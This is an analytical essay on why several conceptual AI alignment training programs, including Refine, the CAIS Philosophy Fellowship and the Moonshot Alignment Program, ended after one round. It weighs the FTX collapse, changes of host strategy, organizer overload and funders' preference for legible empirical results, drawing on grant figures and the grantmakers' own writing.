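| Month of decision | Grants listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 19 | $731,000 |
| October 2022 | 17 | $792,000 |
| November 2022 | 19 | $486,000 |
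| December 2022 | 3 | $257,000 |
| January 2023 | 13 | $343,000 |
| February 2023 | 17 | $378,000 |
| March 2023 | 29 | $1,191,000 |
| April 2023 | 16 | $550,000 |

The average monthly grant total for November to February was a little under half the average for September and October. Some of the drop may be chance, since a few large grants can change a month's total, and December is slow in many offices. March had the highest total of the eight months. Conceptual programs shared in the recovery. PIBBSS received money from both funders that month, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant for the CAIS fellowship was more than $1 million. The CAIS grant is weaker evidence of what a new proposal could win, because CAIS had advertised the fellowship before the collapse and may already have been promised support.

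The LTFF's worst shortage came later, at the start of July 2023, when it had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that passed its bar. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40–45% of the fund's money in 2022, was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, reported that donations had been falling for a year. Linch blamed much of the fall on the FTX crash and the funding gaps it had left at other organizations, and part of it on poor returns from technology stocks and cryptocurrency.

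Applications to the LTFF had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The collapse can explain only the later part of that increase, because applications had nearly doubled in 2022 and FTX was solvent until that November. Some of the increase came from MATS graduates, who were applying in large numbers for money to continue their research. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, thought their applications were better than usual. An incubator applying to the LTFF that summer would have competed with graduates of MATS, the program Shimi had credited with doing Refine's job.

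The funding shortage then eased fairly quickly. By mid-September 2023 the LTFF had about $3.3 million in new money, including the match, and Linch no longer considered it very short of funds for the next six months. In December, *EA Funds organisational update* (Caleb, 2023) reported that donors had used up the whole $3.5 million match.

These dates fit Refine badly, because it ended more than seven months before the LTFF's reserves ran so low. They fit the CAIS fellowship better, since CAIS would have planned a second round around summer 2023. But CAIS depended on Open Philanthropy, which was giving more than ever.

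### The people who never applied

The FTX explanation is more convincing for programs that never started. Organizers have to turn down other work, recruit mentors and look for housing long before a cohort begins, often before they know whether anyone will fund it. In mid-2022 the risk seemed small because there were several funders to try. After November there were fewer, all of them were raising their standards, and for a while nobody could say by how much. Someone who was already unsure about running a second round, or who had other good work to do, might have dropped the idea without applying, and so would not appear in any list of grants or rejections.

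There is a little direct evidence that uncertain funding discouraged people from starting organizations. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's January post, who knew the work of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that not knowing what Open Philanthropy would fund made them more hesitant to start organizations that would depend on its longtermist teams. Habryka wrote in the LTFF's report that an enormous number of good projects could no longer pay people as much as before, and he wondered whether the fund should cut stipends to cope better with the next shock. Lower stipends would have made short programs less attractive to anyone with a good job.

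Of the six programs considered here, none started between the CAIS fellowship in January 2023 and the Moonshot program and Groundless residency in 2025. The FTX collapse could have caused this gap by making founders afraid to start programs. But the gap lasted well over a year after the LTFF's shortage eased, so the 2023 shortage can explain all of it only if founders stayed afraid long after money was available again. MATS and PIBBSS kept running, which suggests that the collapse did less to deter teams that already had a track record and a funder.

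A draft budget or schedule for a second Refine cohort, abandoned after 8 November, would be strong evidence that the collapse mattered. For the field as a whole, the best evidence would be the LTFF's and Open Philanthropy's files of rejected and withdrawn applications. If proposals for conceptual programs nearly stopped after November 2022 while other applications kept rising, that would support the idea that founders were discouraged. Evidence that founders kept applying and funders thought their proposals poor would count against that idea. Open Philanthropy's tiered list would also show whether small training programs were near the new cutoff. Several readers asked to see the list, and a few organizations offered to have their own rankings published, but the January post gives only the overall percentages.

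### Money in 2026

AI safety as a whole is not short of money now. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main funders with estimates of their giving. These add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. Even if a large share of that goes to other risks, funding for AI safety has probably grown a great deal in a year.

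The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and announced its closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that grants to individuals and companies caused legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. It does not give the FTX collapse as a reason. It also notes that other funders were now trying to work out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes similar early-stage grants.

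Several funders are now looking for founders. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organizations, with first grants of $200,000 to $2 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that became a large grantmaker this year, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project and aims to decide in about four weeks. Refine's stipends would fall near the bottom of that range.

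The large total available from these programs may not include any money for conceptual research. Manifund lists one fund close to the subject, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. If a conceptual incubator failed to raise money in 2026, the reason would more likely be doubts about its subject, organizers or results than a general shortage of funding.

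## When the host organization or the organizer moves on

An incubator with money and willing participants can still stop because its host or organizer no longer wants to run it, or no longer can. The host may change its strategy. The organizer may find a better use of their time, burn out, or find the program too much work for one person. Outsiders find these causes hard to tell apart because they often leave the same public trace, a web page saying that applications are closed.

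What would have saved the program depends on why it closed. If the host lost interest, the organizer could have taken the program to another host. If the organizer preferred other work, the host needed a replacement. A burned-out organizer needed rest and probably a different way of working afterwards. An overloaded organizer needed more staff or a smaller program, and a replacement working alone would soon have been overloaded too.

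Each cause should also leave different evidence. A host that changes strategy usually changes its other projects at about the same time. An organizer who has found better work tends to start it soon and say so. Overload shows up as missed deadlines and tasks that nobody else could do, even when the organizer wants to continue. Evidence of burnout has to come from the organizer or someone they told, because the same long hours exhaust some people and not others.

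One cause can lead to another. Overload can cause burnout, and a tired organizer may sincerely believe that another job is a better use of their time. A host's new strategy can also make other work more attractive to an employee who runs a program there, as may have happened at Conjecture.

### Conjecture's changes of direction

Conjecture started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. In its first months it pursued several kinds of research at once, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), conceptual work on language models, and epistemology. Refine added five more people with their own research directions. By November, Conjecture had concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that its conceptual work on language models had gone much more slowly than expected.

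Conjecture had already begun replacing long studies with short cycles of trying something and reviewing the result. It reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six, which suggests the change began around late September, while Refine was still running. The company had also set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, and dropped its early doubts that AI labs could be brought to coordinate on safety.

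The larger changes became public later. Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*, a page collecting the company's research, dates its first proposal for cognitive emulation to 25 February 2023. Cognitive emulation means building AI that reasons in steps people can understand and has predictable limits on its abilities. Conjecture thought such systems would be much simpler to build than a fully aligned general AI and made them its main research direction. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change.

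In October 2023, Conjecture proposed an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In December 2024, it published a plan for what it called cognitive software. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI.

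Conjecture's change of direction began before Refine ended and continued long afterwards. The shorter research cycles, the product arm and the interest in coordination were in place by 23 November 2022, when Conjecture announced there would be no second cohort. Cognitive emulation, the consortium and the software plan came later, so they could have contributed to the decision only if the company had privately settled on them months before publishing. There is little sign of that in the November review, where Conjecture promised an agenda combining interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and tools for researchers.

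Conjecture kept epistemology, including Shimi's research team, when it narrowed its focus. That suggests it wasn't simply abandoning conceptual work, since the team would have been an obvious thing to cut. In Conjecture's account of Refine, Shimi called the team's approach promising "to me and Conjecture". Because he and his employer wanted the same thing, we can't tell from their posts who persuaded whom. The narrower focus probably made it easier for Shimi to choose research over training, but there is no evidence that it forced him to.

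Refine also probably didn't end for lack of another host. Conjecture mainly provided an office and administration, which other organizations could have supplied. Finding another organizer would have been harder.

In a later online discussion of Refine, the alignment researcher who had found Shimi's test too harsh agreed that three months was too short, but thought a longer program would be demanding to run. This researcher would have been comfortable running one only if it was flexible enough not to hold its participants back. Another person offered to help with the design, the grant applications and perhaps the mentoring, if somebody else took the lead. Refine had admirers and potential helpers, but apparently nobody who wanted to take over from Shimi. It suffered from key-person dependence, meaning that it could not run without one particular organizer.

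### The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship

CAIS was another small host with several projects. It was founded by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and had fourteen employees and collaborators, according to its *About Us* on the fellowship's website. Its own research team worked on experiments. CAIS wanted philosophers because the field's basic concepts were still unclear, and it cited Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers as examples of philosophers who had already helped develop the field.

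The fellowship ran full-time from January to August 2023. Besides the $60,000 award and housing support, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* offered to cover student fees. Fellows had to do their existing research in their free time unless it suited the program. One interested reader commented on the announcement that they were unsure about taking seven months off from a PhD that year.

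CAIS had advertised the fellowship mainly to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, but the fellows included Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University, and Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at a philosophy institute in Australia. CAIS also listed work under the fellowship by other philosophers, including Elliott Thornley, Jacqueline Harding, Nathaniel Sharadin, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow and Mitchell Barrington.

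CAIS asked the fellows to find an unclear idea in the safety literature, analyze it with philosophical methods and publish something that could guide other people's decisions. They heard from thirteen guest speakers, including the philosophers Hilary Greaves and L.A. Paul and the DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah.

Papers came out quickly. Thornley had released a draft by 20 February, and several more papers followed in May, around the program's midpoint. Their subjects included whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe and what an AI that wants to be shut down would be like. While the program's news page was still active, CAIS counted 18 original papers, on topics such as interpretability, corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and worlds with several powerful AI systems. The count was 21 by December 2023 and above 25 by 2026, perhaps because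 academic papers often take years to be published.

Not everything on the list was conceptual alignment research. Harding, D'Alessandro and two colleagues argued in a journal article that language models cannot replace human participants in research, which is mainly a point about scientific method. The fellows also wrote newspaper articles on AI and gave interviews. This range of work fits a program that wanted academic philosophers to take up AI safety, but the paper count overstates how much alignment theory the program produced.

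The money came from the $1,433,000 grant that Good Ventures dates to February 2023. Open Philanthropy, which recommended it, said the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. By February the fellowship had been running for a month and the conference was over, so the grant paid at least partly for work that had already begun.

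One CAIS fellow's $60,000 award was more than Refine paid in stipends to all five of its participants combined, so a second round at CAIS would have cost much more than a second Refine.

### Why CAIS ran no second round

CAIS considered a second round, at least in principle. Oliver Zhang had told a prospective applicant that a repeat would probably depend partly on the first round's results, and the fellowship's web page invited visitors to sign up for announcements of future programs. There is no sign that CAIS set a budget or dates for a second round, or called for applications. It now lists the fellowship among its past projects and has published no reason for stopping.

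CAIS reported good results from the fellowship. *Center for AI Safety's 2023 Year in Review* (2023) credits the fellows with starting three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, two books, and a special issue of a journal that received over 30 papers. CAIS has an interest in praising its own program to donors, and its staff may have been less impressed in private. But CAIS was still calling the fellowship a success in 2026, so there is no good reason to assume that the fellowship stopped because it had missed its goal.

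A change of strategy at CAIS is a more plausible explanation. When it launched the fellowship, CAIS said its mission was to promote safety through technical research and through advocacy among machine learning researchers. In May 2023, halfway through the program, it published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of experts and public figures signed. By December it was advising government bodies in Britain and the United States and had made more than 50 major media appearances. For 2024 it planned projects on biological risks, international coordination, and technical research to support safety standards and regulation.

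The timing fits, because CAIS's public role was growing just when it would have had to plan a second cohort. But nobody at CAIS has linked the two, and it kept helping other researchers. In February 2023 it had opened a cluster of powerful computers that safety researchers could use for free, and by November it had around 200 users. Later CAIS ran a competition for new safety benchmarks and published a textbook and course. If CAIS changed its field-building strategy, it moved toward projects that could serve many more people than a twelve-person residential fellowship.

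The fellowship may also have achieved enough of CAIS's aims. One was to encourage conceptual safety research among philosophers outside the cohort, and the fellows could continue that from their own universities. The University of Hong Kong scheduled a workshop on AI benchmarks for March 2024, which CAIS announced as fellowship news. The special issue probably reached more philosophers than another cohort would have, and at a much lower cost. Given Zhang's answer, CAIS probably didn't plan the fellowship as a one-off, but it could have decided after the first round that one was enough.

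The organizers' circumstances are harder to judge. Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks all signed the announcement, so CAIS probably depended less on one person than Refine did. Still, in an organization of fourteen, one person may have done most of the daily work and then left or taken on another project. A list of the fellowship's staff, with the dates they joined and left, would help settle this, as would minutes from any meeting in the second half of 2023 at which CAIS discussed repeating the fellowship.

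CAIS's 2026 fellowship is the best available clue to why its philosophers' program had no second cohort. The fellowship ran from 1 June to 21 August, and CAIS described the philosophers' program as similar in size. *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), CAIS's advertisement for it, invited research on the distribution of power and wealth, the oversight of AI developers, and competition between states. CAIS was therefore willing to host visiting academics again when their subjects matched its newer interests. This suggests that CAIS changed its strategy rather than lost interest in fellowships generally, though it may have lacked staff or money for a second cohort in 2024 and found them by 2026.

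### The Moonshot Alignment Program

The organizer of the Moonshot Alignment Program, who ran the small group AI Plans, wanted to continue but could not keep up with the work. The program drew 298 applicants. By the organizer's estimate in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, about half had PhDs, and the applicants included senior researchers and engineers from companies such as Nvidia and Meta.

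The trouble began with a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which turned out to cover everyone who applied. The organizer had expected more technical teammates to write it. But a good reviewer also needed to communicate well, understand what alignment research requires, have several free hours a day and want to read applications. Only the organizer met all of these conditions. At fifteen minutes per application, the reviews would have taken one person about 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

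A teammate tried to speed up the reviewing by writing software based on a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that turns many pairwise comparisons into a single ranking. The organizer suspected that this was too complicated for the job but did not want to discourage a volunteer. Fixing and improving the software took several days, and reviewing by hand proved faster.

Writing the research guides caused a further delay. Moonshot had several tracks, and each needed a guide to where participants should start. Even a high-level overview required working through a large amount of reading and mathematics first, so the guides were harder to write than the organizer had expected. The more technical teammates also found this very hard. The program started two weeks late and was still disorganized at that point.

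About 15 people took part, roughly 5% of those who had signed up. The organizer blamed the delay and the disorder, which surely drove away some participants. But the 5% figure doesn't show how many people dropped out, because Moonshot never meant to accept everyone and signing up for an online program takes very little effort. We can't say how much damage the two weeks did without knowing how many applicants Moonshot accepted, or how many would have come if the program had started on time.

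Some of this work was unnecessary. A reader pointed out that feedback for rejected applicants was not central to the program, and that the organizer could have dropped it or sent it a month after the program ended. One person might have managed a smaller Moonshot that used existing reading lists. The organizer reached a similar conclusion and planned to promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants next time, give the rest a prepared explanation, and start with a reading list instead of full guides.

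Some of the changes AI Plans planned would reduce its dependence on the organizer more than others. It had gained a well-organized teammate who was considering becoming a co-founder, and two people with stronger technical backgrounds. They could take over some of the screening and writing. The organizer also planned to learn much more mathematics, which would improve the guides but wouldn't help if the organizer fell ill or took another job.

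It is unclear whether the next round took place. In the comments on the account, a reader recommends a 2025 review of alignment research, so the exchange probably dates from the end of that year or later. By then the organizer was also writing an introduction to the alignment problem and thinking of reviving a platform for peer review. If Moonshot doesn't return, the organizer's move to a new project may explain it better than the failure of the first round.

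### What organizers have said about burnout

In their public accounts, the organizers of Refine, the CAIS fellowship and Moonshot do not give burnout as a reason for stopping.

The Moonshot organizer came closest to describing burnout. After the program, they moved to CEEALAR, a residence in England for people working on problems such as AI safety, and wrote that living there was much better for their stress, anxiety, insecurity and mental health. They were reporting earlier strain, but not burnout, and the same post is full of plans for the next round. They also listed learning a lot about alignment and meeting senior researchers as benefits of the program.

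Shimi left Refine for research he was eager to do, which doesn't suggest that he was worn out. Many Conjecture staff said that the company's first eight months had been the hardest they had ever worked, but they were describing the whole company and called the experience "galvanizing". When Shimi named tolerance for the emotional difficulties of independent research as a trait to look for, he was writing about participants.

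Burnout may have closed some programs, although no case is documented. The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that burnout was rare, because people may not want future employers or funders to read about it, and someone who is exhausted is unlikely to write a long retrospective. Private interviews with former organizers would be more informative, particularly if they included people who planned a program but never opened it, but nobody has done them yet.

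### Whether these weaknesses are peculiar to conceptual programs

Almost any small project can lose its host or its organizer. Local clubs close when the secretary moves away, and young companies often fail when a founder leaves. If conceptual incubators are no more vulnerable to this than other small projects, losing a host or organizer may explain why one of them closed, but it can't explain why this kind of program would close sooner than others.

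Much of what went wrong at Moonshot supports this objection because it had little to do with alignment theory. A coding course could just as easily have promised too much feedback or lost several days to unnecessary software. CAIS's possible change of strategy is equally ordinary, since nonprofits often drop projects when their priorities change.

The difficulty of writing research guides is more likely to be specific to the subject. Writing one requires understanding the theory well enough to choose what to cover and in what order, and several technically able people at AI Plans struggled to do this. Refine depended on Shimi's knowledge in a similar way, because much of the program consisted of discussing his ideas and getting his comments. A new teacher can reuse last year's exercises in a course with settled material, but an incubator for people with no set agenda has less to hand over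 because its organizer has to respond to new ideas.

People who can lead the discussions that participants come for are also likely to have research of their own, as Shimi did. This makes them hard to keep as organizers, even when they enjoy the work and there is enough money. A host can reduce the problem by hiring a manager for the administration, but the manager can't lead those discussions.

Closure isn't inevitable, though. PIBBSS also works with people whose ideas come from outside the field, and its *Retrospective* records that it ran its fellowship a second time in summer 2023 and then began selecting fellows for 2024. A program can apparently outlast its first round if an organization exists largely to run it. At Conjecture and CAIS, the incubator was one project among many.

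## Funders' preference for legible empirical output

Even with a willing host and organizer, a program needs funding for its next cohort. Some people in conceptual alignment think their programs lose out on funding because funders favor legible output, meaning results that an outsider can judge quickly. Grantmakers largely confirm this preference in their own writing, but there is much less evidence that it caused any incubator to close.

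### The argument

The argument is that conceptual work produces results too slowly for the funding cycle. People who run experiments on models can often show a graph or a benchmark score after three months, while a newcomer trying to work out what it means for an AI to have a goal may have only some notes and a question they are still revising. But an annual program has to apply for funding for its second cohort within months of the first, so the grantmaker sees only what participants could finish by then. If grantmakers also prefer results they can check, they will tend to renew empirical programs and let conceptual ones lapse, including some that would have done more good in the long run.

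AFFINE's organizers emphasized this argument in mid-2026, about a month after their seminar in the Czech chateau. They think researchers have not yet even stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily. In such a field, they argue, the only reliable way to produce something legible within months is to settle on a framework too early and solve problems that fit it. Doing this brings funding and status, and most training programs expect results in a few months. Newcomers who could have worked on the foundations end up working on more accessible but less important problems.

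The organizers tried to remove this pressure by telling their thirty participants that nobody would judge them on output. The participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers said it worked to tell participants outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make much progress on in a month. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, but the organizers dismissed such numbers and said they couldn't measure what they had really been aiming for. A grantmaker who accepts this has little basis for a funding decision except trust in the organizers.

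AFFINE's argument is mainly about which problems people choose. AFFINE names no program that closed for lack of legible results, and it found a private funder for the seminar. Using the argument to explain closures would also require evidence that funders refused to renew programs, which is the hardest part to document.

Some conceptual programs also produced a fair amount of work. Shallow Review, a website that sorts alignment research by agenda, lists only ten papers under agent foundations, but the CAIS fellows produced 21 papers in 2023, and CAIS still ran no second cohort. A funder might have counted those papers and still been unsure whether they brought anyone closer to safe AI, because a journal's approval shows only that a paper is competent philosophy. Refine, which produced about 25 forum posts of early thinking, fits the argument about legible output better. But it was Shimi who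 judged Refine a failure within weeks, and he had spent three months discussing the ideas with the posts' writers.

### Three different complaints about funders

People who complain that funders neglect theory may mean that funders dismiss it, can't judge it, or rarely receive good proposals for it. A complete set of grant files would contain different things in each case.

| If funders mainly... | Applications for theory | Rejections | Grant sizes |
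|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss theory as such | Steady at first, then falling as people give up | Common even for well-known theorists | Small, whoever applies |
| Reject what they can't evaluate | Steady | Concentrated among newcomers and unfamiliar approaches | Large for people whom experts vouch for, small trial grants for others |
| Receive few good proposals | Few, or many weak ones | Common only for weak proposals | Normal for good proposals, with money left over |

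Rejection counts alone aren't enough to tell the last two explanations apart, because a grantmaker who doesn't recognize good theory proposals will also report seeing few of them. To tell them apart, experts in theory would have to reread the rejected applications. Even that would miss people who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

### What grantmakers have written

The most direct account from a large funder is Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a guide to its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals. Of the 21 research areas it covers, Open Philanthropy marked seven as favorites, all of them experimental, and said it would set a high bar for three others. Two of those three were conceptual: clearer thinking about AI risk, including research on the nature of agency, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy wrote that the work on risk and agency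 had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that the new plans had failed to make clear progress. It also wrote that it "may lack the expertise" to pick out the useful proposals in either area.

Open Philanthropy gave the same warning about expertise for more transparent neural network architectures, where applicants had to build a working language model. It gave no such warning for mathematical theories of why training leads a network to learn one behavior rather than another, as long as researchers checked their claims against real networks. It named one mathematical topic, estimating the probability of very rare misbehavior, as a favorite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It was therefore open to theory, but considered experiments the better way to answer questions about current models wherever possible.

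The entry conditions would have been a bigger obstacle for newcomers. Applicants who wanted to study agency needed a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects. Those with a new plan for superintelligence needed a record in a hard field with little feedback, though they could ask for a three- or six-month planning grant to develop the idea and find partners. Such a grant resembles what Refine offered, but most of Refine's participants would have struggled to qualify. An incubator would more likely have applied to the team that funds training programs. The guide is therefore better evidence about the prospects of an incubator's graduates than about those of the incubator, though a funder of training also has to consider how graduates will fare.

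Ryan Kidd of MATS similarly wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that he didn't really know how to evaluate the basic research PIBBSS supported and would rather defer to experts, whom he hoped PIBBSS could supply. He still gave it $25,000 from money that Manifund let him give away, because he thought the large funders had moved toward applied research and neglected basic research that might matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He gave the smallest amount the project would accept, partly to let other donors consider it and partly because PIBBSS already had a large budget.

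Experienced grantmakers have this problem too. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, grantmakers rarely have deep models of any area without many years of prior experience, so they struggle to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook. The LTFF tried to get around this by relying on people who spent most of their time on research or running organizations and made grants on the side. The problem also extends beyond AI. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the blog Astral Codex Ten, which funds projects on many subjects, gave money to 42 of 654 applicants and turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

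Grantmakers are also short of time. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants and expected them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year. That would average at least $17 million each. Someone giving away that much can't easily spend a week understanding the theory behind a $50,000 proposal, and a proposal with a clear experiment takes less effort to assess.

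Some evidence suggests that good proposals are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at "how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones it found. He was talking about technical safety as a whole. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the main text of its 2025 call. That suggests money wasn't the main limit. But "shovel-ready" is partly a test of legibility, because people still looking for the right question can't have a finished plan for answering it.

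These accounts fit the second complaint best. Grantmakers seem willing to fund theory when they can judge it or when someone they trust vouches for it. In a review of its 2025 grants, Manifund said that public comments from Evan Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study how training data and network design determine a model's behavior in new situations. Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to Timaeus totaling $1,557,000. The LTFF had likewise backed Vanessa Kosoy largely on references. Newcomers rarely have such references, though an incubator with a respected mentor could help them get some.

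### How training money is divided

*Why I funded PIBBSS* describes a shift in what large funders support, but gives no figures. The natural place to look for them is Manifund's Trace database, which *Announcing Trace* describes as a collection of more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. Trace sorts grants by cause area, such as AI safety, but not by whether a program trains theorists or experimenters, so a researcher would have to find the training programs and classify them one by one.

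A small version of this exercise is possible with the published grants to the programs discussed so far. The figures below exclude individual research grants and introductory courses. Refine's grant is not listed by name, so its figure is an estimate of the participants' stipends.

| Program | Documented funding, 2022–2026 | Research |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship, with workshop and prizes | $1,433,000 | Conceptual |
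| Refine | About $45,000 | Conceptual |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | $15,000 | Conceptual |
| AFFINE seminar | $5,000, plus an unknown private sum | Conceptual |
| PIBBSS | $1,991,000 | Mixed |
| MATS | $316,000 | Mixed |
| ARENA, through Conjecture | $224,000 | Empirical |

Conceptual programs received about 37% of this total, which certainly overstates their share of funding across the field, because the list started from conceptual programs and includes only an early grant to MATS, which has since supported 446 researchers. If MATS had spent $9,000 on each of them, the amount Refine paid in stipends, the conceptual share would fall to 19%. At $30,000 each, half the size of a CAIS award, it would fall to 9%. The true share is probably below a fifth and could easily be below a tenth.

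Other errors understate the funding for theory. A month in a chateau for thirty people must have cost AFFINE's private funder far more than $5,000. PIBBSS received other grants, some of which paid for theory, and some MATS money goes to training theorists. Kidd estimated in 2024 that about half the technical research at MATS was basic research, a category in which he included agent foundations, interpretability and the testing of models.

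Trace could improve on this estimate, but it also has gaps. It labels its guesses, but for some funders they make up most of the total. Manifund notes, for example, that Trace estimates the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's all-time giving at $47 million but can itemize only 9% of it. Official lists are incomplete too. Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant that the funder announced in July 2026.

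The most serious problem is that funders almost never publish the applications they reject. A conceptual share of 10% could mean that funders turned away many good programs, or that hardly anyone proposed one. Figures from Bergal and colleagues imply that the LTFF dismissed about a quarter of its applications without a full review, and outsiders can't tell how many of those were for theory.

One recent funding round is an exception. The funding website grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026, and *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* told applicants that their proposals would be mostly public. According to Manifund, 33 of 581 applications received money. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing. Someone could sort all 581 by type of research and compare the success rates. The comparison would be more informative about individual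 researchers than about incubators, because the grants ranged from $5,000 to $50,000. It would also reflect the judgment of three reviewers, one of whom was Kidd.

### Theory that did get funded

The largest recent source of money for theory is the Alignment Project, a government program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI deliberately concentrates on subjects it thinks the AI safety community underrates, including information theory, computational complexity and game theory. Some of the project's advisers, such as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, want provable guarantees that a system is safe.

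More than 800 applications arrived for the first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff shortlisted 101 and, after expert review, funded 60. Several of the 60 are plainly theoretical:

- Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
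- John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a project on what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI.
- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto proposes to use game theory to get provable guarantees about groups of AI agents, as CIFAR (2026) describes.

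Other projects are experimental. One, at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), is developing ways to counteract a model's awareness that someone is testing it.

These grants are strong evidence against the claim that funders dismiss theory as such. Van Roy's project is clearly conceptual alignment research. The sums were also large. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million each and a total of more than £27 million (about $36 million). By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, and its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* includes "conceptual approaches" in the work it wanted to support.

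However, the theorists who received this money differ from the people incubators look for. Most are senior academics who bring methods from established disciplines, where reviewers already know what a good result looks like. The Alignment Project judged every submission on feasibility, actionability and the team's ability, among other things. A newcomer with an unusual idea and no settled question would do badly on all three. The project therefore gives little reason to think that a new Refine would find funding easily, and it may not last. UK AISI expected in *Our priority research areas* to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

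Grants to training programs are more relevant evidence, and PIBBSS is the best example. Its grants from 2022 to 2025 show that funders can keep renewing a program that includes a good deal of theory. But PIBBSS became more interested in experimentally testable theory during that time, so its survival doesn't show that a program without that interest would have fared as well.

### The case for caution

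Funders had reasons for caution that didn't depend on a bias against theory. The early results were weak by the organizers' own standards. Shimi scored Refine at zero out of five. In a reply to Kidd, Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, wrote that after its first two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects lead to nothing useful because they lacked feedback. Ammann is sympathetic to theory and knew this research far better than most grantmakers, so an outsider's misunderstanding can't explain her disappointment.

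Legible results also protect funders from favoritism. AI safety is a small field in which grantmakers and applicants often know each other. A commenter on the LTFF's closing announcement expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. If a program asks funders to trust its organizers and wait several years, well-connected organizers will get that trust most easily. A benchmark score is a crude measure, but applicants can earn one without knowing any funders.

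The main objection to this caution is that it can rule out the kind of work that founds a science. In the same discussion, Adam Scholl agreed that most such work had depended on some contact with experiment, but often in ways the scientists of the time wouldn't have recognized. He doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their research as relying on quick feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. PIBBSS's research director, Lucas Teixeira, thought it would, and said he'd be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the practical engineering of their day.

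Neither side can settle this with three famous examples, because the slow, illegible research programs that failed are mostly forgotten. The case for caution is also stronger when money is scarce. In mid-2023, the LTFF was putting grants that had passed its bar on hold, so a speculative second cohort would have displaced something that looked better. With AI safety funding now well above $1 billion a year, a funder could run several small conceptual programs for five years and accept that most will fail.

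### Whether a funder refused any closed incubator

No closed incubator is publicly known to have applied for funding for a second round and been refused. Conjecture itself decided not to run Refine again, and there is no sign that it asked the LTFF to pay for another round. Moonshot named no funder, and its organizer wanted to continue.

CAIS comes closest to fitting this explanation, because Open Philanthropy's exit grant came just when a second cohort would have needed funding. But an exit grant ends support for a whole organization, and neither Open Philanthropy nor CAIS has said that the fellows' output influenced the decision. That output was also unusually legible for conceptual work, so a preference for legibility would be an odd reason to stop funding CAIS.

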